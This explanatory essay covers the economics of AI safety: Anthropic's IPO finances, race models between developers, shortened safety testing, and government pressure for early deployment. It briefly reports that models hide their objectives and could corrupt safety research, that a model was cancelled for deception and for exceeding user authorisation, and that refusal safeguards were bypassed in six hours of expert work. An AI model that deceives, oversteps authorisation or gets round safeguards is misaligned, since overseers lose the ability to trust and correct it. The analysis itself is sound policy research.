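A company might pay for research into how deep learning works if understanding made its products safer and more profitable, but rivals can use the results too. Suppose a billion dollars of research would save each of five companies 600 million, for a total of 3 billion. If the results became public, the company that paid for the research would get back only 600 million. Now suppose the same billion would buy a better model that earns the company 2 billion, including 1.5 billion from rivals' customers. The company would pay for the model, even though the five companies as a group would end up half a billion worse off.

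Amodei has said that Anthropic's early interpretability work had no commercial value. The company funded it anyway, so companies don't always need a commercial incentive to pay for such research, particularly when their founders care about the question. Some kinds of understanding also pay for themselves, such as scaling laws and the rules for choosing learning rates, which save money on the next training run. A company can keep such knowledge secret for a while. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially in industries where customers need explanations. Private investors are most likely to neglect research that mainly prevents harm to outsiders.

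Capability isn't fully protected from copying either, because developers can train their own system on the outputs of someone else's model, a practice called distillation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, which also brings in revenue because the copiers pay for access. But a copier still needs chips and its own training run, whereas a published explanation is free to every rival with researchers who can apply it.

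Developers rarely publish separate figures for the two kinds of spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this research, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share.

### Revenue and commitments

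Anthropic had to provide unusually detailed accounts to sell shares to the public. It filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Such filings must include audited annual accounts, so the most reliable revenue figure is the one for 2025, which was 4.59 billion dollars according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The third-quarter figures are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that one unnamed person told Reuters in October that OpenAI had given investors an annualised figure of 50 billion dollars.

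| Figure | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | 4.59 | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic, revenue, April to June 2026 | 11.56 | Company |
| Anthropic, revenue, July to September 2026 | 16.96 | Company, unaudited |
| Anthropic, operating result, April to June | +0.97 | Company |
| Anthropic, operating result, July to September | −0.57 | Company, unaudited |
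| Anthropic, cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.8 | Company, unaudited |
| Anthropic, purchase and lease commitments | 895.4 | Company |
| Anthropic, further expected payments without fixed amounts | 150 to 175 | Company estimate |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | 50 | One unnamed source |

The accounts also show a net loss of 104 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026, but the operating result is a better guide to the business. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that holders can exchange for shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The third-quarter operating loss included a 2 billion dollar non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about 1.4 billion dollars.

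Anthropic rents most of its computing, so much of the capital expenditure appears in its suppliers' accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital expenditure from about 32 billion dollars in 2023 to about 91 billion in 2025. Suppliers want some assurance that customers will pay for the new data centres, and long contracts provide it.

In its first filing, Anthropic disclosed computing commitments of at least 518 billion dollars over ten years. It either can't cancel about 80 per cent of them or has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on Reuters. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in that filing and that the amendment put the total at 895.4 billion. Some contracts are easier to cancel.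 *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, describes an agreement with SpaceX at 1.25 billion dollars a month that either side could cancel with ninety days' notice.

Such commitments make waiting less attractive. In the earlier example, waiting for research to identify the failures was worth 6 billion dollars because the company could avoid spending 10 billion on a project that would fail. If the company has to pay the 10 billion anyway, waiting is worth 0.4 × 25 − 10, which is zero. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes 69.8 billion dollars over the next twelve months, or about 5.8 billion a month. Holding back one new model wouldn't waste all of this, because customers would keep using the older ones.

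### What Anthropic told investors about risk

The calculations above assume a company that wants only profit, which Anthropic's legal form doesn't require. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven co-founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to release a model early. But the founders own about 10 per cent of the company, so they do have money at stake.

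The founders also believe they have a commercial reason to hurry. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models develop their successors, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The models already do part of this work. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

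Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that this could weaken its control. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research", so a model with the wrong aims could spoil the work meant to find the problem. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". CBS News adds that flaws might pass from one model to the next and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic also can't guarantee that the rest of the industry will adopt similar safeguards.

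Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable danger, because shareholders can sue over any the company omits, so the warnings are poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks these outcomes are. thezvi even finds that the filing plays the dangers down. But the warnings do show that investors bought shares after Anthropic had told them in writing that it might be unable to test its own products in time.

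### The share sale

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in any initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached $115 and closed just above $97, 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At about $97 a share, Anthropic was worth approximately $1.3 trillion counting existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those it may still have to issue.

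Even professionals disagreed widely about the company's value. According to The Tech Portal, Morningstar put the fair price at 92 dollars a share, while Melius Research expected 155 within two years. Prospective buyers had estimated the company's value at up to 2 trillion dollars in early October, but were discussing 1.2 to 1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

If investors eventually pay 25 times a company's annual profit, a value of $1.8 trillion requires $72 billion in annual profit. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $68 billion, so its shareholders are counting on future annual profits larger than its current revenue.

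Most AI valuations assume that capability and revenue will grow without interruption, according to the Miami Herald, which reports advice to include cases where a company has to pause or stop. Including these cases may change the price only modestly. Suppose Anthropic is worth 1.8 trillion dollars if nothing goes wrong and 0.3 trillion if regulators force it to stop after a serious failure. A 10 per cent chance of a stop lowers the expected value by about 8 per cent, to 1.65 trillion. An investor who takes that risk seriously may still oppose a delay that would cost the company more than 8 per cent of its value.

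### The case that investors are wrong

Some of the money invested in AI companies returns to the investors as revenue. If a chipmaker invests 10 billion dollars in an AI company that then spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports 10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought 26 billion dollars of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, and Anthropic buys computing from several of them.

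Circular financing can't be the main explanation of demand in Anthropic's case, because the 26 billion is less than 3 per cent of its commitments and its revenue comes mostly from businesses that use Claude. The more serious problem is that one failure could damage several companies. Google holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than 100 billion dollars at the offer price and expects about 121 billion in payments from it. capefearadvisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about 35 billion dollars of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees 29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google could lose an investment and a customer at once, and Broadcom could have to repay the debt it guaranteed.

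Customers' gains are harder to find. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo says AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with payroll records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average.

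The Danish workers had much weaker models than those of 2026, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. Slok's claim is about profits, which may stay flat even if AI works, because companies that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. Anthropic reports that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and that the number paying at least 100,000 dollars a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900. This growth suggests that businesses find AI useful, although they might also be spending to experiment or to keep up with competitors, before they know whether it is profitable.

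Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 145 per cent (about $6.8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent (about $5.4 billion) in the third. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so one slower quarter is weak evidence of a bubble. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

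Anthropic would need roughly 155 billion dollars of revenue a year, 2.3 times its current rate, to meet its computing commitments while spending the same share of revenue on computing as in the third quarter, about 59 per cent. After the next twelve months, 825.6 billion dollars of those commitments will remain, or about 92 billion a year if the company pays them evenly over nine years. Some payments run until 2045, which would lower the annual figure, but Anthropic will probably have to buy more computing than it has ordered so far.

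### Telling a sound investment from a bubble

The share price won't settle the dispute soon. The firm Truist studied 32 very large share offerings and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year of trading, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Some such companies do well later. Amazon lost more than 90 per cent of its value after the 1990s technology boom, but people who kept their shares still made a great deal of money.

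Evidence about paying customers would be more informative. If the investment is sound, customers will renew at prices that cover the computing they use and a share of the cost of training the next model. Revenue will keep growing among customers who don't depend on AI investors for funding. In a bubble, sales would drop once investors stopped funding the buyers or developers raised prices to cover their costs, and the rented chips would sit idle.

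Large companies that buy AI could test whether they gain anything from it, as medical researchers test drugs. A bank with 400 branches could give an AI system to 200 chosen at random and compare their costs and output with those of the other 200 after a year. If the branches with AI did no better, the bank would have good reason to cancel the system, and similar results elsewhere would support Slok's view.

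The pressure to deploy would not fall much whether the investment proved sound or turned out to be a bubble. If it is sound, developers will find it easier to raise money for the next model. If it is a bubble, they will still owe their suppliers for capacity they have reserved, and selling access to existing models will be the quickest way to pay. Even if developers went bankrupt, their models might stay in use. When telecommunications companies failed in the early 2000s, other companies bought their fibre-optic cables cheaply and kept using them.

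A crash would probably slow the training of larger models, which would give researchers more time to study the existing ones. But it might also reduce funding for that research, since developers short of cash have good reason to cut work that brings in no revenue. The company in the example would wait if it had to pay for the harm to others, whether or not its investors had overpaid for their shares.

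## How competition between companies shortens the time for safety work

How much a company loses by delaying a release depends on whether its rivals delay too. If every developer tested its next model for another three months, each would probably keep its place in the market, but one that did so alone might lose customers to the others. All of them may therefore test less, although each would prefer that everyone tested more. Economists call this a collective action problem.

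### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical model of a race to build AI. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its system, if it wins, will work without causing a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

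Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so ability matters more compared with cutting corners when μ is larger. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this usually won't make up for a lack of ability, but if μ is 0.1, a team that drops all precautions always beats a fully careful rival.

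If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its score rises by ε, so it now also wins when its capability is below the best rival's by less than ε. Its capability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ.
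- Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains it se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and it now wins with a system that is less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team lowers its safety if the gain is larger than the loss and raises it if the gain is smaller. Teams stop adjusting when the two are equal:

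se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ/(ne) is more than 1, they choose full safety, s = 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and the probability rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose s = 2/5, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

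In a model of two bitter rivals, both teams do worse if both reduce safety. Each wins half the time whatever safety level they share, but each team's expected value is 0.25 if both choose a safety level of s = 1/2 and 0.5 if both choose full safety. Companies could lower e, the enmity between them, by promising in advance to share any enormous profits, since losing would then be less bad for them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study such a promise.

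### Knowing how rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for better-informed teams, which each know their own capability x but not their rivals'. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take more risk than capable ones.

If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up lets the leader win only if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e exceeds 1, which means that a leader with a narrow lead chooses less safety.

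The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know. The formulas only partly support this. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability, but it can be lower when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, as the lower half of the table shows. The order changes again when capability matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 3, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know nothing, 15 per cent if each knows its own capability and 30 per cent if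 each knows both teams' capabilities.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought research teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish scores on the same benchmarks and can use each other's products, so the right-hand column is probably nearer to the present situation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models rivalry between states and finds that they compete less if they learn they are far apart, and harder if they learn they are close.

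### Models in which companies can react

The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and never see how the others respond. Real developers release several models a year and can slow down or speed up when a rival does. When economists include these responses in their models, information about rivals can make a race safer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep each other from racing because each knows that if it resumes, the other will too. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder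 to maintain if firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that resumes racing can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists study firms that can stop for good. If each firm learns slowly enough that its rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if it knew the other had. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to see its rival stop may wait for the rival to go first. These results apply to disasters that would also ruin the firms. A firm has less reason to hold back if only outsiders would suffer.

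More competitors usually make the problem worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the same industry resources are split among more firms, they put more into speed and less into safety. Firms may even race towards a system they expect to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, they conclude that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution.

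Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects less from one firm's restraint because rivals in the model slow down only part of the way in response. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. However, Gan assumed the 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition to match that speed. The 69-month figure therefore shows how much competition could matter if the scenario is right, but does not estimate its actual effect.

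In Gan's comparison of policies, making every laboratory use 25 per cent of its computing for safety, instead of 5, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent if they keep racing. A shared rule on speed lowers it to 4 per cent. If speed itself is dangerous, most of the danger remains when companies agree on audits and safety budgets but not on speed.

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a game where a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Each unsafe move also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, players were about as reckless with a maximum of 90 per cent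 as with 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

A further search for patterns showed that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These patterns fit the idea that caution depends on what rivals do, but they still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. A volunteer's setback in a game is also very different from a disaster that harms everyone.

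### When it pays to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the best-known reply to the pessimistic view, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can reduce spending on safety, but argue that companies can change the payoffs. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else.

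Suppose a company earns 10 if both it and its rival are careful and 3 if both are careless. If only one is careless, that company earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. Carelessness then pays more whatever the rival does, and both end up with 3. Now suppose fines and lost customers reduce the 12 to 8. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, the company does better to be careful when

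10p > 8p + 3(1 − p)

which means p above 60 per cent. If customers also reward a company for being careful alone, so that it earns 2 instead of nothing, p needs to be only a little over 33 per cent. Askell and colleagues accordingly list five things that help: trust that others will be careful, a large benefit when everyone is, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from being careless alone, and a large shared loss when everyone is careless.

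Drug companies also benefit from getting to market early, but they don't abandon safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies face the same pressures, but less strongly, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and limited liability reduces the courts' influence.

Askell and colleagues also doubt two assumptions behind the race models. One is that it pays to be first, which may be wrong because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The other is that the race has a finish. If it doesn't, companies compete continually to stay ahead, and the winner of one round gets no lasting prize. They still expect such a race to reward speed if the lead is valuable and the companies are close together.

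### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let only a limited number of people try it, partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft presented a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology for its search engine, Bing.

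An advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent Alphabet lost about 100 billion dollars in market value on 8 February. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced insults and threats in long conversations, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment which found that it wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch.

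Google's chatbot launch is the clearest case of a rival's release changing a company's judgement about when to deploy. Google had held its chatbot back for over a year, then launched one less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, with no public sign that it had solved the problem of wrong answers in the meantime. But Google may also have waited because a chatbot threatened its income from search advertising. If so, competition removed a commercial reason for delay as well as a safety reason.

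### Models that companies held back

Anthropic had a chatbot ready in 2022 but didn't release it, in part because it feared setting off a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started one. Holding back gained perhaps half a year at most. Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much commercially in the long run, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue had apparently overtaken OpenAI's.

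In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its model Mythos, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, from general release. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which appeared to be nearly as good at such attacks, and relied on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around them with six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release. The safeguards may have been good enough, but Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave the public little protection once OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

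In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear lead in the strongest models at the time. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release anyway suggests that it was not under extreme pressure to be first.

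Still, the cancellation probably did OpenAI little harm. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold it back. thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. In *AI #194*, thezvi noted that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, before OpenAI's replacement came out.

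### From months of testing to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. A company spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful for staff but that OpenAI hadn't cut corners.

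In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers only days to test its models for safety. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but all of them relied on the Financial Times report.

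OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. This is plausible, and a new version of a familiar model may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. But one person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, and a test that lasts a few days would probably have missed them. The reports are fairly good evidence that testing got shorter and that launch dates put pressure on testers, but they don't show how many faults reached the public as a result.

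### Does first place last?

The lead in model quality changes hands quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, versions of GPT-4 held first place until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them in March 2024. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st. The votes are a rough guide to capability because they measure what users like in short exchanges. But the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model of April 2026 was only three to six months behind the leading models, which also suggests that technical leads are short.

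A lead in customers can last longer than a lead in technology. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, long after other companies had matched its models, and many of those users had probably never tried an alternative. Bing gained less than one percentage point of the search market in the year after it added a chatbot ahead of Google. Businesses switch more readily than consumers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of corporate spending on access to language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent by mid-2025, while Anthropic's reached 32 per cent.

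Being first therefore helped OpenAI a great deal with the general public, but it mattered much less for companies selling to businesses. Neither market was winner-take-all, unlike the race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A company that comes second with a good product can earn tens of billions of dollars, so e is well below 1 for ordinary sales.

### Does safety work slow a product down?

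The 2013 model also assumes that every precaution slows development, which isn't always true. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions using people's ratings of their answers, a method that came partly out of safety research. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same approach, so work on making models do what people want helped create the product that started the rush.

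Competition can discourage precautions that customers never notice. A month spent searching for ways to misuse a model delays its launch, and fixing any problems found delays it further. Refusals can also annoy people with legitimate requests.

Customers have rarely had a clear choice between a safe AI product and a dangerous one. The closest example is self-driving taxis. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise's competitor Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, provided over 4 million paid rides that year.

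Safety was good business in that market, where everyone could see the accident and tell whose car was responsible, and a regulator could stop the service. But when a language model helps someone write a phishing email, the victim usually can't tell which model was used, or that one was used at all. Anthropic's success with businesses doesn't settle whether safety is good business for language model companies either, because its models were also particularly good at programming, and nobody has separated the effect of that from the effect of its reputation for safety.

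### Race or ordinary rivalry

Most of what companies do under competitive pressure is ordinary product rivalry. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026 by Nikkei's count, and the large American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. Many of these were variants. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and said it cost about 75 per cent less to run than the previous version. Such price cuts benefit customers and do not show whether anyone skipped a safety test.

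Product rivalry can shorten testing, and it probably did for Bard and GPT-4o. But it doesn't explain why a company would accept a serious risk of disaster to release a model a few weeks earlier, when its competitors are likely to catch up in a few months. To accept that risk, a company would have to believe that some future lead will be permanent. Anthropic has a reason to believe this because it plans to have its models develop their successors, and whoever automates AI research first might pull further ahead each month. No lead has grown this way so far, but past leads are weak evidence because the automation of AI research has only begun.

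The heads of the companies describe their situation as a collective action problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Amodei said he would prefer it, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Speakers who expect no agreement risk little by making such statements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports, and this plan is a better test of whether they mean it. By Gan's reasoning, the body would reduce the danger much more if its rules covered speed as well as safety measures.

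Better records could show how much competition reduces safety. Developers could give an outside auditor the date on which testing of each model began, the planned release date and every later change to the schedule. The auditor could then compare models that were about equally new to see whether testing was shorter when a competitor was about to launch. To find out whether shorter testing mattered, testers could continue for six months after each release and count the serious faults they first found in that period.

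## Why governments want AI deployed early

A government could solve the companies' collective action problem by making every developer test its models for the same minimum time. But governments have their own reasons for wanting AI deployed soon. They hope it will bring economic growth, they don't want a rival's armed forces to get the technology first, and they want other countries to build on their chips and technical standards.

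### Plans for growth

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Donald Trump's statement that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It lists over 90 federal actions, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025). It calls on agencies to remove rules that slow AI and to issue data centre permits faster. The plan identifies slow adoption by large organisations, more than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to AI's benefits.

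America's AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes it hard to use them where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and more government testing of frontier models for security risks. But none of its measures to speed up deployment depend on the results.

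China's State Council, its cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guidelines in August 2025. The council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 in fields that include industry, research, health care and government, and it asks for long-term investment to support this. The guidelines list black-box models and invented answers as risks and call for monitoring and emergency response. They left in place an earlier rule that requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch.

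Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, called for a twentyfold increase in public research computing by 2030. Clifford supported continued funding for the government's AI safety institute. He also wanted regulators to report every year how they had helped AI innovation, but he proposed no new duties for developers. If the reports didn't lead regulators to do enough for innovation, he suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials that existing rules would forbid.

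Delay is expensive if these governments are right about growth. If AI would raise the output of a 30-trillion-dollar economy by 2 per cent, each year of delay costs 600 billion dollars. A year's delay that removed a 10 per cent risk of an accident would be worth that cost only if the accident would do more than 6 trillion dollars of damage. However, governments only hope for the 2 per cent, and the Danish study of chatbots at work provides little support for it. A government could also delay only the dangerous uses and keep most of the growth.

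### The Pentagon's timetable

The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system may do something other than what its users intend. He did not estimate either risk.

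The memorandum sets up seven projects, and each must show results to its first users within six months. One gives commercial models to three million civilian and military staff. Another develops AI agents to help with decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth pointed to money that Congress had already approved but gave no total.

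The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. He also required officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days, and new contracts to allow the military "any lawful use" of a model.

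The best argument for deploying AI early is that approval can take longer than a model stays up to date. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary responsible for research, complained in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department had never used AI to its full potential. But the same pressure for speed applies to office work and to attacks, even though a mistake about a target can kill people and a bad summary of a contract only wastes somebody's afternoon.

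### Chips and standards

Governments also compete over whose technology other countries use. Under the American plan, the Commerce and State Departments are to help companies export AI systems to allies. If a foreign ministry builds its services on American chips and models, switching to Chinese ones later will be expensive. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

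The United States limits which chips China can buy, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip available to China under licence. He said it had drawn few Chinese orders because China was building its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. American officials who expect this advantage to end one day have a reason to use it before then.

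### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem that arises when states arm to protect themselves. Each state's weapons make the others less safe, so they arm too, and all of them may end up worse off. The table applies the idea to two states deciding whether to deploy a military AI system now or wait until they understand it better. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

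| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

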